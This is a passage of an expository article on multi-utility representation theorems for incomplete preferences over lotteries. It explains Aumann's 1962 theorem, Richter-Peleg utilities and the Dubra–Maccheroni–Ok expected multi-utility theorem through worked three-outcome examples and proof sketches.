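# Multi-utility representation theorems for incomplete preferences

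## What is a preference with gaps, and what does it mean to represent it by a set of utilities?

A preference relation records which options a decision-maker regards as at least as good as which others. Economists usually assume that the relation is complete, meaning that of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. Under that assumption and a few more, a single utility function can describe the relation by giving better options higher numbers. But many preferences have gaps, which are pairs of options that the decision-maker does not rank. A patient may be unable to rank a drug that brings partial relief against an operation that brings either a full cure or nothing. A board that endorses a change only when all its members favour it will be unable to rank many contested plans. A single utility function cannot describe a gap, because one of any two real numbers is always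 at least as large as the other. Multi-utility representation theorems give conditions under which a set of utility functions can describe a preference with gaps, so that one option is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high a number.

### Preorders and lotteries

The notation x ≽ y means that x is at least as good as y. Even without completeness, we require the relation to be reflexive, so every option is at least as good as itself, and transitive, so if x ≽ y and y ≽ z then x ≽ z. A relation with both properties is called a preorder. If x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, x is strictly better than y (x ≻ y). If both hold, the decision-maker is indifferent between them (x ∼ y). If neither holds, x and y are incomparable.

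Neither indifference nor incomparability involves a strict preference. But someone who is indifferent between x and y (x ∼ y) has compared them and judged them equally good, so anything better than x is also better than y. This inference can fail when x and y are incomparable, as the example below will show.

In most of the theory, the options are lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The probabilities are known, as with a fair die, so any gap in the preferences comes from the values of the outcomes, not from doubt about the chances. For lotteries p and r and a number α between 0 and 1, the mixture αp + (1−α)r gives p with probability α and r otherwise.

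### The theorem for complete preferences

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the standard theorem in 1947. The first of its four axioms is completeness, which multi-utility theory drops, and the second is transitivity. The third is independence, which means that mixing lotteries p and q with any lottery r in the same proportion leaves their ranking unchanged: p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1−α)r ≽ αq + (1−α)r, for any α strictly between 0 and 1. The fourth is continuity. In one of its several versions, if p ≻ q ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. A preference relation that meets all four axioms has a utility function u on outcomes such that p ≽ q exactly when E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u), where E_p(u) is the expected utility of p, the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability under p. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, like a temperature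 scale.

Independence is a condition on preferences over chance mixtures, not over mixtures in general. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) point out in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that few people's preferences over blends of coffee, milk and sugar satisfy it. The ingredients of a blend affect one another, whereas a lottery yields only one of its outcomes.

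The proof uses completeness to assign utilities. With finitely many outcomes, we give the worst outcome utility 0 and the best utility 1. To find the utility of an outcome in the middle, we compare it with a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability q and the worst otherwise. The middle outcome is better when q is near 0, and the lottery is better when q is near 1. At some q in between, the two are equally good, and that q is the utility of the middle outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern illustrated the method by offering someone either one unit of a good for certain or a chance of two units. If the person could state no preference, von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probability of getting two units to be the ratio of the two utilities. This inference requires completeness, because without it the lack of a stated preference could reflect either a tie or a gap.

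They still had doubts about the axiom. They thought it might be more realistic to allow for a person who can say neither which of two options is preferable nor that they are equally desirable, and they regarded how often this happens as a question of fact. Elsewhere in the book, in a remark that McCarthy and colleagues quote, they called it "very dubious" whether treating completeness as valid is appropriate or even convenient. They defended the axiom partly by pointing out that the rival method of the day, the indifference curve, needed completeness too. Without completeness, they wrote, a mathematical theory was still possible and would lead to a many-dimensional, vector notion of utility. They found that more complicated and less satisfactory, and did not develop it.

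Aumann (1962) gave the first systematic treatment in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He thought all the axioms were implausible as descriptions of people, but found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". He showed when an incomplete preference still has a single utility function that respects all its strict preferences and indifferences. If such a function gives x a higher number than y, then y is not strictly better than x. But as Andrikopoulos (2020) observes in *Characterization of the existence of semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations*, we cannot tell from the numbers whether x is strictly better than y, since the two may be incomparable.

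### The unanimity formula

A set of functions can keep the information that a single function loses. A set U of utility functions on outcomes is a multi-utility representation of ≽ when, for all lotteries p and q,

p ≽ q exactly when E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U.

The words "exactly when" place two requirements on U. If the decision-maker ranks one lottery at least as high as another, every function in U must give it at least as high an expected utility. If the decision-maker does not, at least one function must give it a lower one. It follows that one lottery is strictly better than another when every function gives it at least as high an expected utility and at least one gives it a higher one. Two lotteries are indifferent when every function gives them equal expected utilities. They are incomparable when one function gives the first a higher expected utility and another gives the second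 a higher one. If U has only one member, no lotteries are incomparable, and the formula is von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

For any non-empty set U, the relation ≽ defined by the formula is reflexive and transitive, because "at least as large as" is reflexive and transitive for numbers. It also satisfies independence, because for each u the difference in expected utility between αp + (1−α)r and αq + (1−α)r is α times the difference between p and q, so it has the same sign. With finitely many outcomes, the rankings are also preserved in the limit, because weak inequalities still hold when both sides converge. Independence and some form of continuity are therefore necessary for such a representation. The converse is harder, because we start from a preorder with these properties and have to find U.

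### An example with three outcomes

Let there be three outcomes, W (worst), M (middle) and B (best). For the patient these might be no relief, partial relief and a full cure. Let U contain two functions, written as their values for W, M and B in that order:

u1 = (0, 0.3, 1) and u2 = (0, 0.7, 1).

Both u1 and u2 rank B above M and M above W, but M has utility 0.3 under u1 and 0.7 under u2. A lottery that gives B with probability q and W otherwise (q is now a number, not a lottery) has expected utility q under both functions. Comparing this lottery with M for certain therefore means comparing q with 0.3 under u1 and with 0.7 under u2.

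| Chance q of B | By u1 | By u2 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | M higher | M higher | M strictly better |
| 0.30 | equal | M higher | M strictly better |
| 0.50 | lottery higher | M higher | incomparable |
| 0.51 | lottery higher | M higher | incomparable |
| 0.70 | lottery higher | equal | lottery strictly better |
| 0.80 | lottery higher | lottery higher | lottery strictly better |

M is at least as good as the lottery when q ≤ 0.3, and the lottery is at least as good as M when q ≥ 0.7. The preference has a gap when q is strictly between 0.3 and 0.7, where neither option is at least as good as the other. The decision-maker is not indifferent at any value of q, even 0.3 or 0.7, because at each of those values one utility function gives a tie and the other does not. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's procedure for measuring the utility of M therefore fails, because it requires a single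 q that makes the two options equally good.

Tossing a coin does not close the gap either. The lottery with q = 0.5 is worth 0.50 under both u1 and u2, while a fair coin toss between M and that lottery is worth 0.40 under u1 and 0.60 under u2, so these two are incomparable as well. Independence requires this, because the axiom would fail if mixing created a ranking where there was none before.

### Why a gap is not a tie

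The patient who cannot choose between M and the lottery with q = 0.50 is not indifferent between them. To see why, raise q to 0.51. The new lottery is strictly better than the old one, since it has a higher expected utility under both functions. If M and the old lottery were equally good, then by transitivity the new lottery would be strictly better than M, but M and the new lottery are still incomparable. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Any improvement to one option would break a tie, but incomparability can persist through many small improvements. Here it holds for every q strictly between 0.3 and 0.7.

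The test has a weakness when applied to real people, because it depends on indifference being transitive. Someone who cannot notice small differences might call M equal to both the old lottery and the new one, and still have no gap of the kind meant here. Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2024) discuss such relations, called semiorders, in *Partial Representations of Orderings*. In the standard numerical model of a semiorder, one option is strictly better than another only if its utility is higher by more than a fixed threshold, say 1.

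A second improvement separates the two explanations. Suppose the person strictly prefers q = 0.51 to q = 0.50 and q = 0.52 to q = 0.51, but has no strict preference between M and any of the three lotteries. The threshold model cannot produce this pattern, because the utilities of the best and worst lotteries would have to differ by more than 2, yet both would have to be within 1 of M's utility. The pair u1 and u2 can produce it. If a person discriminates finely among the lotteries but ranks none of them against M over a wide range of q, that is much better evidence of a gap than a single improvement that leaves a lottery unranked against M.

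### Stochastic dominance

First-order stochastic dominance, which economists and statisticians have long used, has exactly this structure. When the outcomes are sums of money, one lottery dominates another if, for every sum, its chance of paying at least that much is no lower. This holds exactly when every utility function that never falls as money increases gives the first lottery at least as high an expected utility. Anyone who never prefers less money can therefore accept the ranking without deciding how much risk to bear. Here U is the set of all such utility functions, which is so large that many pairs of lotteries are left unranked.

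The set of all functions with u(W) ≤ u(M) ≤ u(B) gives the same ranking of W, M and B. Under this larger set, M and the lottery are incomparable for every q strictly between 0 and 1. The smaller set containing only u1 and u2 represents a patient who has ranked more pairs.

### Without lotteries a representation is almost free

So far the functions in U have had to work through expected utility. Drop that demand, treat the options as bare objects with no probabilities in them, and every preorder has a multi-utility representation. For each option z, define a function u_z on the options:

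u_z(x) = 1 if x ≽ z, and u_z(x) = 0 otherwise.

To prove that these functions represent ≽, first suppose x ≽ y. Whenever y ≽ z, transitivity gives x ≽ z, so u_z(x) = 1 whenever u_z(y) = 1, and no function gives y a higher value than x. Conversely, suppose every function gives x at least as high a value as y. Since y ≽ y by reflexivity, u_y(y) = 1, so u_y(x) = 1, which means x ≽ y. The proof uses only reflexivity and transitivity. Bosi and colleagues cite this general result from Evren and Ok's *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* (2011) and add that only preorders have such a representation.

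McCarthy and colleagues credit the idea to Ok (2002), *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, while Bosi and colleagues trace it to earlier work by Vladimir Levin. Ok looked for a vector of continuous or semicontinuous utilities (a semicontinuous function may jump, but only in one direction), which would be more useful than a collection of functions that take only the values zero and one, and obtained it for preferences that are "not too incomplete". Evren and Ok later found that the conditions for representations with such functions are "surprisingly weak", except where the set of functions has to be finite.

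Some preferences cannot be represented by a finite set of utilities. For example, a buyer might rank one car above another only if it has every feature of the other and at least one more. With ten possible features, representing this preference takes at least ten functions, and with infinitely many features no finite set is enough. If the number of options is finite, a finite set always exists. For this case, Aryal (2025) shows in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* that the collection of all functions that respect a given preorder recovers it exactly and can be described by finitely many linear inequalities.

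One could also treat lotteries as bare objects and define a function u_z for each lottery z. The formula would hold, but the functions would not be expected utilities. In the example, u_M gives 0 to W and 1 to B, so if it were an expected utility it would give 0.5 to an even chance of the two. It gives 0 instead, because the even chance is not at least as good as M. As q rises, u_M stays at 0 until q reaches 0.7, where it jumps to 1.

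One cannot always replace the u_z with better-behaved functions such as expected utilities. Suppose someone ranks lotteries over W, M and B by the chance of avoiding W, and uses the chance of B only to break ties. This relation is a complete preorder that satisfies independence, yet no set of expected utilities represents it. Let q be an even chance of W or B, and let p be an even chance of W or M. Moving any amount of probability in p from W to M makes it strictly better than q. Every u in a representing set would therefore have to give the shifted lottery at least as high an expected utility as q. This holds however small the shift, so in the limit every u would have to give p itself at least as high an expected utility as q. By the unanimity formula, p would then be at least as good as q. But q is strictly better, because it has the same chance of W and a higher chance of B. Continuity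 excludes such preferences.

The theorems about lotteries therefore require much more than the u_z provide. In the three-outcome example, once W and B are set at 0 and 1, the numbers 0.3 and 0.7 determine the ranking of every pair of lotteries, whereas one must already know the whole ranking to write down the u_z. The expected multi-utility theorem, which Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok published in 2004, gives conditions under which independence and continuity guarantee that a set of expected utilities represents the preference.

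## What did Aumann prove in 1962, and what does a single agreeing utility leave out?

Four decades before the expected multi-utility theorem, Aumann asked how much of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory still holds if we drop completeness but keep a single utility function. He showed that with finitely many outcomes, a function that agrees with the preferences exists under weak conditions, and anyone who maximises it makes acceptable choices. But we can no longer recover the preferences from the function.

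### Aumann's case against completeness

Aumann rejected completeness as a norm partly because people may feel unable to answer honestly about very hypothetical choices they will never face. Other choices are too complex for intuition, and people may prefer not to decide. People may also be willing to state only rough preferences. In Aumann's example, someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and has the opposite preference when the two chances are swapped, but will not name the exact chance at which cocoa and the lottery are equally good. Aumann doubted that rationality requires them to name one.

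A defender of completeness can reply that people would settle hypothetical and complex choices if they had more time and attention. This reply is less convincing for the cocoa drinker, whose options are simple and familiar. The cocoa drinker's preferences have the same structure as the patient's in the three-outcome example.

### The theorem

Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, uses the term Aumann utility for a function u on outcomes that meets two conditions for all lotteries x and y:

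- if x ≻ y, then E_x(u) > E_y(u);
- if x ∼ y, then E_x(u) = E_y(u).

The conditions place no restriction on incomparable lotteries. Aumann proved that with finitely many outcomes, a preorder on lotteries has such a utility if it satisfies independence and the following continuity condition for all lotteries x, y and z:

if αx + (1−α)y ≻ z for every α with 0 < α ≤ 1, then z is not strictly better than y.

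In other words, if mixing any amount of x into y, however small, produces something strictly better than z, then z cannot be strictly better than y. However, y and z may still be incomparable.

The condition rules out the preference that ranks lotteries first by how unlikely W is and uses the chance of B only to break ties. Under this preference, an even chance of W or B is strictly better than an even chance of W or M, but mixing any amount of M into the second lottery reverses the ranking.

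Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom would have excluded too much, including the patient's preferences, which satisfy Aumann's weaker condition. As McCarthy and colleagues state the axiom, if x ≻ y ≻ z, then some mixture of x and z is strictly better than y, and another is strictly worse. The patient's utility functions u1 and u2 value M at 0.3 and 0.7. M is therefore strictly better than L(0.3), the lottery that gives B with probability 0.3 and W otherwise, and L(0.3) is strictly better than W. But u1 gives M and L(0.3) the same expected utility, so adding any chance of W to M makes it worse than L(0.3) by u1. No mixture of M and W is therefore strictly better than L(0.3), which violates the axiom.

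Aumann also considered a stronger condition, which starts from the same premise but concludes that y is at least as good as z. McCarthy and colleagues note that he found it too strong for his purposes. The condition became important later, when theorists wanted to recover the whole preference relation.

### Why the condition is enough

We can prove the theorem geometrically. With n outcomes, each lottery is a list of n probabilities, so the difference x − y is a list of n numbers. Let S be the set of all positive multiples of differences x − y where x ≻ y. Independence and transitivity imply that the sum of any two members of S is also in S. An Aumann utility is then a linear function that is positive on every member of S and zero on the difference between any two indifferent lotteries.

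If z ≻ y, then v = z − y is in S. Suppose that −v were a limit of members of S. In a finite-dimensional space, we can approach any limit point of a convex set along a straight line from inside the set. After scaling the differences down if necessary, there would be a lottery x such that every mixture of x and y that gives x positive weight is strictly better than z. Aumann's condition rules this out, because z ≻ y.

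So −v is neither in S nor a limit of points in S. By the separating hyperplane theorem, some linear function is never negative on S but is negative at −v, and therefore positive at v. This means that for each strict preference, some linear function agrees with it and reverses no other preference.

It remains to combine these functions into one. Start with any of them. If it is zero on some member of S, add another that is positive there, and repeat. Each new function reduces the dimension of the set of differences on which all the chosen functions are zero. The process therefore stops after at most n − 1 functions, and their sum is positive on all of S. The sum also respects indifference. If x ∼ y, we can add any multiple of x − y, positive or negative, to a member of S and stay in S. Unless the sum were zero on x − y, a large enough multiple would make it negative somewhere in S. (If there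 are no strict preferences, a constant function will do.)

In the patient's case, u1 assigns the same utility to M and L(0.3), and u2 assigns the same utility to M and L(0.7). Their average gives M a utility of 0.5, which differs from the utilities it gives L(0.3) and L(0.7).

### Maximising an Aumann utility

An option in a menu is maximal if nothing else in the menu is strictly preferred to it. Any option with the highest expected utility under an Aumann utility must be maximal, because a strictly preferred option would have a higher expected utility. Evren describes this as the main merit of Aumann's approach, and points out that the result needs only the condition on strict preferences. Someone with incomplete preferences can therefore find a maximal option by ordinary maximisation.

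With W and B fixed at 0 and 1, the patient's Aumann utilities are exactly the functions that give M a value strictly between 0.3 and 0.7. This excludes u1, which gives M and L(0.3) equal values although M is strictly better. Someone who maximised u1 might therefore choose L(0.3) when M was available.

### Extending a relation and representing it

The patient finds M incomparable to L(0.4), L(0.5) and L(0.6), but the Aumann utility that gives M the value 0.5 gives it a higher expected utility than L(0.4), the same as L(0.5) and a lower one than L(0.6). If we knew only this function, we could mistake the equality for indifference and the two inequalities for strict preferences. The same function is also an Aumann utility for a patient whose gap runs only from 0.49 to 0.51 and for one with no gap, so we can't tell these patients apart from the function alone.

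An Aumann utility extends the preference relation to a complete ranking, which keeps every strict preference and indifference but also ranks each incomparable pair as one or the other. A representation has to let us recover the original relation, including which pairs are incomparable. Gorno and Monteiro (2021), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, describe this as the difference between one-way and two-way representation. A one-way representation lets us infer a utility ranking from a preference, but not the reverse. The unanimity formula for a set of utilities allows both inferences, while a single utility does so only when the relation is complete.

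The loss also affects predictions of choice. In each of the menus {M, L(0.50)} and {M, L(0.51)}, both options are maximal. No single agreeing utility can have exactly the maximal options as its maximisers in both menus, because it would have to give L(0.50) and L(0.51) the same value as M, and L(0.51) is strictly better than L(0.50). Gorno and Monteiro use a similar three-option example to show that the function must sometimes vary with the menu. They also prove that if a preorder has any function that respects its strict preferences and indifferences, then for each menu it has such a function whose maximisers are exactly the maximal options. These functions need not be expected utilities.

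### The corrections of 1964 and 2019

In 1964 Aumann reported that his Theorem B was false as stated and that his Theorem C needed a corresponding correction. Theorem B implied that if a menu consists of all mixtures of finitely many lotteries, every maximal lottery in it maximises some Aumann utility, so one could find all the maximal lotteries by trying every Aumann utility in turn.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Let the outcomes be nothing and three prizes: an apple, a pear and a cake. Someone strictly prefers one lottery to another in just two cases: when it gives a higher chance of the cake and no lower chance of either fruit, or when it gives the same chances of the cake and the pear and a higher chance of the apple. Any other two distinct lotteries are incomparable. The relation is odd, but it satisfies both independence and Aumann's condition. To check Aumann's condition,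 note that a strictly better lottery never has a lower chance of any prize. If every mixture of x and y with some x in it is strictly better than z, then y has at least as high a chance of each prize as z, so z cannot be strictly better than y.

Now suppose this person can choose nothing, a coin toss between the apple and the pear, or any mixture of nothing and the toss. Getting nothing is maximal, because neither the toss nor any of the mixtures meets either test for being strictly better. But getting nothing doesn't maximize any Aumann utility over these options. If nothing has utility 0, the apple must have positive utility, because it is strictly better than nothing. The pear cannot have negative utility, because adding any chance of the cake, however small, makes it strictly better than nothing. The coin toss must therefore have positive expected utility.

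Aumann's stronger condition removes the problem here. Mixing any chance of the cake into the coin toss makes it strictly better than nothing, so under that condition the toss itself would have to be at least as good as nothing, and getting nothing would no longer be maximal. Aumann showed that Theorem B holds under either of two stronger forms of his original condition, or if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, as u1 and u2 define the patient's. Gorno and Monteiro add that the continuity assumption in Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem is also strong enough for Theorem B.

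Aumann published another corrigendum to the 1962 paper in 2019, which corrects "a minor error" according to the Econometric Society's *Online Comments*. The proof above does not depend on Theorem B or Theorem C, so it still shows that an Aumann utility exists for finitely many outcomes.

### Infinitely many outcomes

The proof stopped adding functions because the space had finite dimension, but with infinitely many outcomes it may never stop. In *Existence of a utility in infinite dimensional partially ordered spaces*, Kannai (1963) gave an example of a preference order on a space of countably infinite dimension that has no utility. He also found necessary and sufficient conditions for a utility to exist in various linear spaces. Lotteries form a space of countably infinite dimension when there are countably infinitely many outcomes and each lottery can yield only finitely many of them.

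Aumann's stronger condition restores the result for such spaces. McCarthy and colleagues show that under this condition and independence, countably many expected utilities are enough to represent the relation. Adding these utilities, with weights that shrink fast enough for the sum to converge, gives an Aumann utility. Kannai's example must therefore violate the stronger condition.

In uncountable dimension, even a full multi-utility representation does not guarantee an Aumann utility. McCarthy and colleagues construct a counterexample that can be read as a case of stochastic dominance. In this reading, the outcomes form an uncountable list, built from the ordinal numbers, in which every outcome has an immediate successor that is worse. One lottery is at least as good as another if, for each place in the list, it has at least as high a chance of an outcome at or before that place. These chances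 are expected utilities, so the relation has a multi-utility representation. A function that respected every strict preference would have to leave an interval between its values for each outcome and its successor. These intervals could not overlap, so each would contain a different rational number. But there are only countably many rational numbers, so no such function exists.

An Aumann utility can exist even when there are uncountably many outcomes. For example, stochastic dominance over sums of money between 0 and 100 has one, the sum of money itself, because a lottery that strictly dominates another has a higher average payout.

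### Options that are not lotteries

A function that respects all strict preferences and indifferences is called a Richter-Peleg utility, whether or not the options involve probabilities. It is named after Richter and Peleg, who in 1966 and 1970 gave sufficient conditions for one to exist. An Aumann utility is a Richter-Peleg utility on lotteries that is also an expected utility.

For preorders, we now know exactly when a Richter-Peleg utility exists. Call a set of options increasing if, whenever it contains an option, it also contains everything at least as good. A preorder has a Richter-Peleg utility exactly when there is a countable list of increasing sets B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, such that whenever x ≻ y, at least one of the sets contains x but not y. Gorno and Monteiro trace this result to work by Herden in 1989. Given the list, we can define

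u(x) = the sum of 1/2ⁿ over every n for which Bₙ contains x.

If x is at least as good as y, every set in the list that contains y also contains x, so u(x) ≥ u(y). If x is strictly better, at least one set contains x but not y, so u(x) > u(y). Conversely, if u is a Richter-Peleg utility, the sets of options whose utility exceeds r, one for each rational number r, form such a list.

It follows that every preorder on a countable set of options has a Richter-Peleg utility, since we can use, for each option z, the set of options at least as good as z. The preference that puts avoiding W first has no such utility, even if we don't require an expected utility. For each positive chance of avoiding W, there would have to be an interval between the utilities of the best and worst lotteries with that chance, and there are again too many intervals to fit on the real line without overlapping. Some theorists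 therefore allow utilities outside the real numbers, such as vectors compared one coordinate at a time. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* derives a representation of this kind from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for complete preferences and from Aumann's theorem for incomplete ones.

Gorno and Monteiro (revised August 2026) extend the existence result to relations that are not transitive. For these relations, a Richter-Peleg utility also requires that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. With countably many options, this condition is sufficient by itself. If we treat a failure to notice a small difference as indifference, the condition excludes semiorders, because x ∼ y and y ∼ z can hold alongside x ≻ z.

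Gorno and Monteiro also apply their result to fairness between generations. They rank infinite streams of utility, which give each generation a number between 0 and 1. One stream is at least as good as another if, after we rearrange finitely many generations in the first, every generation does at least as well as in the second. Total utility respects this ranking when there are finitely many generations, but Basu and Mitra proved in 2003 that no real-valued function does when there are infinitely many. A complete ranking that respects this one still exists, but no real-valued function can represent it.

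## How does the expected multi-utility theorem work?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave no details of their many-dimensional utility. Aumann guessed in 1962 that they meant a map from lotteries to a partially ordered space of several dimensions, and wrote that he could not see how to develop the idea. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) did so in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, using a set of utility functions instead of a vector. They proved that, when the outcomes form a compact metric space, a preorder ≽ on lotteries over these outcomes satisfies independence and closed-graph continuity if and only if a closed, convex set U of continuous utility functions represents it by the unanimity formula.

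A metric space is a set with a distance between any two of its members. It is compact if every infinite sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. Every finite set is compact, and so is the set of sums of money from 0 to 100. The set of all sums of money, with no upper limit, is not compact, because no subsequence of 1, 2, 3, … converges. The set of sums strictly below 100 is not compact either, because 99, 99.9, 99.99, … converges to 100, which is not in the set.

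The graph of ≽ is the set of all pairs (p, q) for which p ≽ q. It is closed if p ≽ q holds whenever lotteries pₙ converge to p, lotteries qₙ converge to q, and pₙ ≽ qₙ for every n. Lotteries pₙ converge to p when the expected value of every continuous function under pₙ converges to its expected value under p. For example, a sure payment of 50 + 1/n converges to a sure payment of 50. Aumann's stronger condition lets only one of the two lotteries vary, and only along a straight line. The two conditions are equivalent when there are finitely many outcomes and ≽ satisfies independence.

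Closed-graph continuity concerns infinite sequences, so no finite record of choices could violate it. Hara, Ok and Riella, in a 2015 draft of *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, therefore call continuity an empirically untestable regularity condition, unlike completeness, transitivity and independence, which describe behaviour. They also point out that the same axioms plus completeness give von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, with a single continuous utility. So on a compact space, dropping completeness changes the conclusion only by replacing the single utility with a set of utilities.

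We have already seen that a relation defined by the unanimity formula satisfies independence and, with finitely many outcomes, continuity. Continuity also holds for any compact set of outcomes, because the utilities are continuous. The rest of the proof constructs U from the axioms.

### Cancelling what two lotteries share

Under independence, as defined earlier, we can mix the same lottery into both sides of a ranking, and we can also remove it. Dubra and colleagues assume only that we can mix it in, and prove that we can remove it.

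Suppose that an even chance of p or r is at least as good as an even chance of q or r. Mix p into both sides, giving it weight 1/3:

⅔p + ⅓r ≽ ⅓p + ⅓q + ⅓r.

Now go back to the original ranking and mix in q instead, also with weight 1/3:

⅓p + ⅓q + ⅓r ≽ ⅔q + ⅓r.

The same lottery appears on the right of the first line and the left of the second, so ⅔p + ⅓r ≽ ⅔q + ⅓r by transitivity. This step preserves the ranking while reducing the weight on r from 1/2 to 1/3. Repeating it reduces the weight to 1/5, then 1/9, then 1/17. In general, each step raises the weight on p and q from α to 2α/(1+α). The weight on r therefore tends to zero, and p ≽ q follows by continuity.

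### The preference cone

The difference p − q lists how the probability of each outcome changes when we replace q with p. In the patient's case, with outcomes in the order W, M, B,

M − L(0.3) = (0, 1, 0) − (0.7, 0, 0.3) = (−0.7, 1, −0.3).

Cancellation implies that only the direction of this change matters, not its size or the lottery we start from. To see why, suppose that r ≽ s and that p − q = λ(r − s) for some positive number λ. Rearranging gives p + λs = q + λr. Dividing by 1 + λ turns each side into a lottery:

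(p + λs)/(1+λ) = (q + λr)/(1+λ) ≽ (q + λs)/(1+λ),

where the ranking follows from r ≽ s by independence. The first and last lotteries both contain s with the same weight, so we can cancel it and conclude that p ≽ q.

For example, suppose one lottery gives W, M and B with probabilities 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20, and a second gives them with probabilities 0.45, 0.20 and 0.35. The first minus the second is (−0.35, 0.5, −0.15), which is half of M − L(0.3). Anyone who considers M at least as good as L(0.3) must therefore consider the first lottery at least as good as the second.

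The preference cone C consists of all positive multiples of differences p − q with p ≽ q. It is built like the set S in the proof of Aumann's theorem, but from weak preferences. By the argument just given, p ≽ q exactly when p − q is in C, so C determines the whole relation. Lotteries p and q are indifferent if both p − q and q − p are in C, and incomparable if neither is. C contains zero because ≽ is reflexive, and it is convex because ≽ satisfies independence and transitivity. If p ≽ q and r ≽ s, then by independence a mixture of p and r is at least as good as the same mixture of q and r, which is at least as good as the same mixture of q and s. By transitivity, the first mixture is at least as good as the last.

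Changes in the three probabilities must add up to zero, so they form a plane, and the patient's cone C is a wedge in that plane with its point at zero. If the patient's preferences were complete, every direction or its opposite would have to be in C, so C would be a half-plane (or the whole plane, if the patient were indifferent between everything). A half-plane has one edge, and essentially only one linear function is zero along that edge and positive inside.

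Without transitivity, C need not be convex. In *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, Hara, Ok and Riella (2019) show that any reflexive relation satisfying independence still has a kind of expected utility representation, which uses a collection of sets of utility functions. In this representation, p is at least as good as q exactly when each set contains at least one function that gives p at least as high an expected utility as q. If the outcome space is compact and the relation is also transitive and continuous, each set can consist of a single function, which gives the unanimity formula again.

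### Why the cone is closed

The proof needs the cone to be closed, meaning that it contains all its limit points. This does not follow immediately from continuity, which means that the relation is closed. Suppose that the differences λₙ(pₙ − qₙ), with pₙ ≽ qₙ for every n, converge to some d. If pₙ and qₙ converge to the same lottery while λₙ grows without bound, continuity implies only that this lottery is at least as good as itself, which does not show that d is in the cone.

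The scaled difference λₙ(pₙ − qₙ) can stay fixed even as pₙ and qₙ converge to the same lottery. Take any lottery r. Let pₙ give M with probability 1/n and r otherwise, let qₙ give L(0.3) with probability 1/n and r otherwise, and let λₙ = n. Both lotteries converge to r, but λₙ(pₙ − qₙ) equals M − L(0.3) for every n.

Removing r solves the problem in this example, leaving M to compare with L(0.3). Dubra and colleagues do the same in general. They write each pₙ − qₙ as γₙ(aₙ − bₙ), where the lottery aₙ covers the outcomes whose probability rises from qₙ to pₙ, bₙ covers those whose probability falls, and γₙ is the total rise. By the previous step, aₙ ≽ bₙ. Since aₙ and bₙ share no outcomes, the absolute changes in aₙ − bₙ add up to 2, and those in λₙ(pₙ − qₙ) add up to 2λₙγₙ. The sequence λₙ(pₙ − qₙ) converges, so its size is bounded (with infinitely many outcomes, this follows from the Banach–Steinhaus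 theorem), and the factors λₙγₙ are therefore bounded too.

If the outcomes form a compact space, so do the lotteries over them, and we can pick a subsequence along which aₙ converges to a lottery a, bₙ to a lottery b, and λₙγₙ to a number λ. The limit d is then λ(a − b), and it is in C because continuity gives a ≽ b. Without compactness, aₙ could be a sure payment of n, which does not converge to any lottery.

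With finitely many outcomes, this proves that C is closed. With infinitely many, a set can contain the limits of all its convergent sequences and still not be closed in the sense the next step requires. The Krein–Šmulian theorem rules this out for convex sets in the kind of space that arises when the set of outcomes is compact.

In *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, Leonetti (2022) treats closedness as the technical difficulty in theorems of this type. He shows in a general setting that a reflexive relation satisfying independence has a multi-utility representation exactly when its cone is convex and closed. The meaning of "closed" depends on which utility functions we allow.

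No set of expected utilities can represent the preference that puts avoiding W first, and the cone of that preference is not closed. The cone contains (−ε, 0.5 + ε, −0.5) for every positive ε, but not the limit (0, 0.5, −0.5), which shifts probability 0.5 from B to M and doesn't change the probability of W.

### How a hyperplane becomes a utility function

Now suppose that p is not at least as good as q, so d = p − q lies outside C. Because C is closed and convex, the separating hyperplane theorem gives a linear function T and a number c with T(e) ≥ c > T(d) for every e in C. Zero is in C and T(0) = 0, so c cannot be positive, and T(d) must be negative. T is also non-negative on all of C, because if T(e) were negative for some e in C, then T(ke) = kT(e) would fall below c for a large enough k, even though ke is also in C.

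With finitely many outcomes, a linear function multiplies the change in each outcome's probability by a fixed number and adds up the results. Call the number for outcome x its utility u(x). Then

T(p − q) = E_p(u) − E_q(u).

The theorem gives a linear function T that is continuous with respect to the convergence of lotteries. Every such T is the expectation of a continuous u, so the hyperplane on which T is zero consists of the changes that leave expected utility unchanged. Continuity matters because, with infinitely many outcomes, some linear functions are not the expectation of any u.

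Let U be the set of all continuous functions whose expectation is non-negative on C. If p ≽ q, then by the definition of U, every function in U gives p at least as high an expected utility as q. If p is not at least as good as q, the separation argument produces a function in U that gives p a lower expected utility than q. Together, these two facts establish the unanimity formula. U is closed and convex because limits and averages preserve weak inequalities.

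This U is far larger than necessary. It contains every constant function and every positive multiple of each of its members, none of which affects a ranking. The uniqueness part of the theorem, which comes next, specifies exactly how much U can vary while representing the same preferences.

When the outcomes are sums of money, we can also require that a lottery be strictly better than any lottery it strictly dominates by first-order stochastic dominance. Dubra and colleagues show that no function in U then falls as money increases, and that for any two sums at least one function gives the larger sum a higher utility. Individual functions can still be flat over a range. For sums from 0 to 100, for example, the set could contain the function min(x, t) for each t from 0 to 100, which rises up to t and is flat beyond it. This set meets the requirement because, for any two sums, the function with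 t equal to the larger sum gives that sum a higher utility. The set represents second-order stochastic dominance, which ranks one lottery above another only when everyone who likes money and dislikes risk would agree.

### Recovering the patient's utilities

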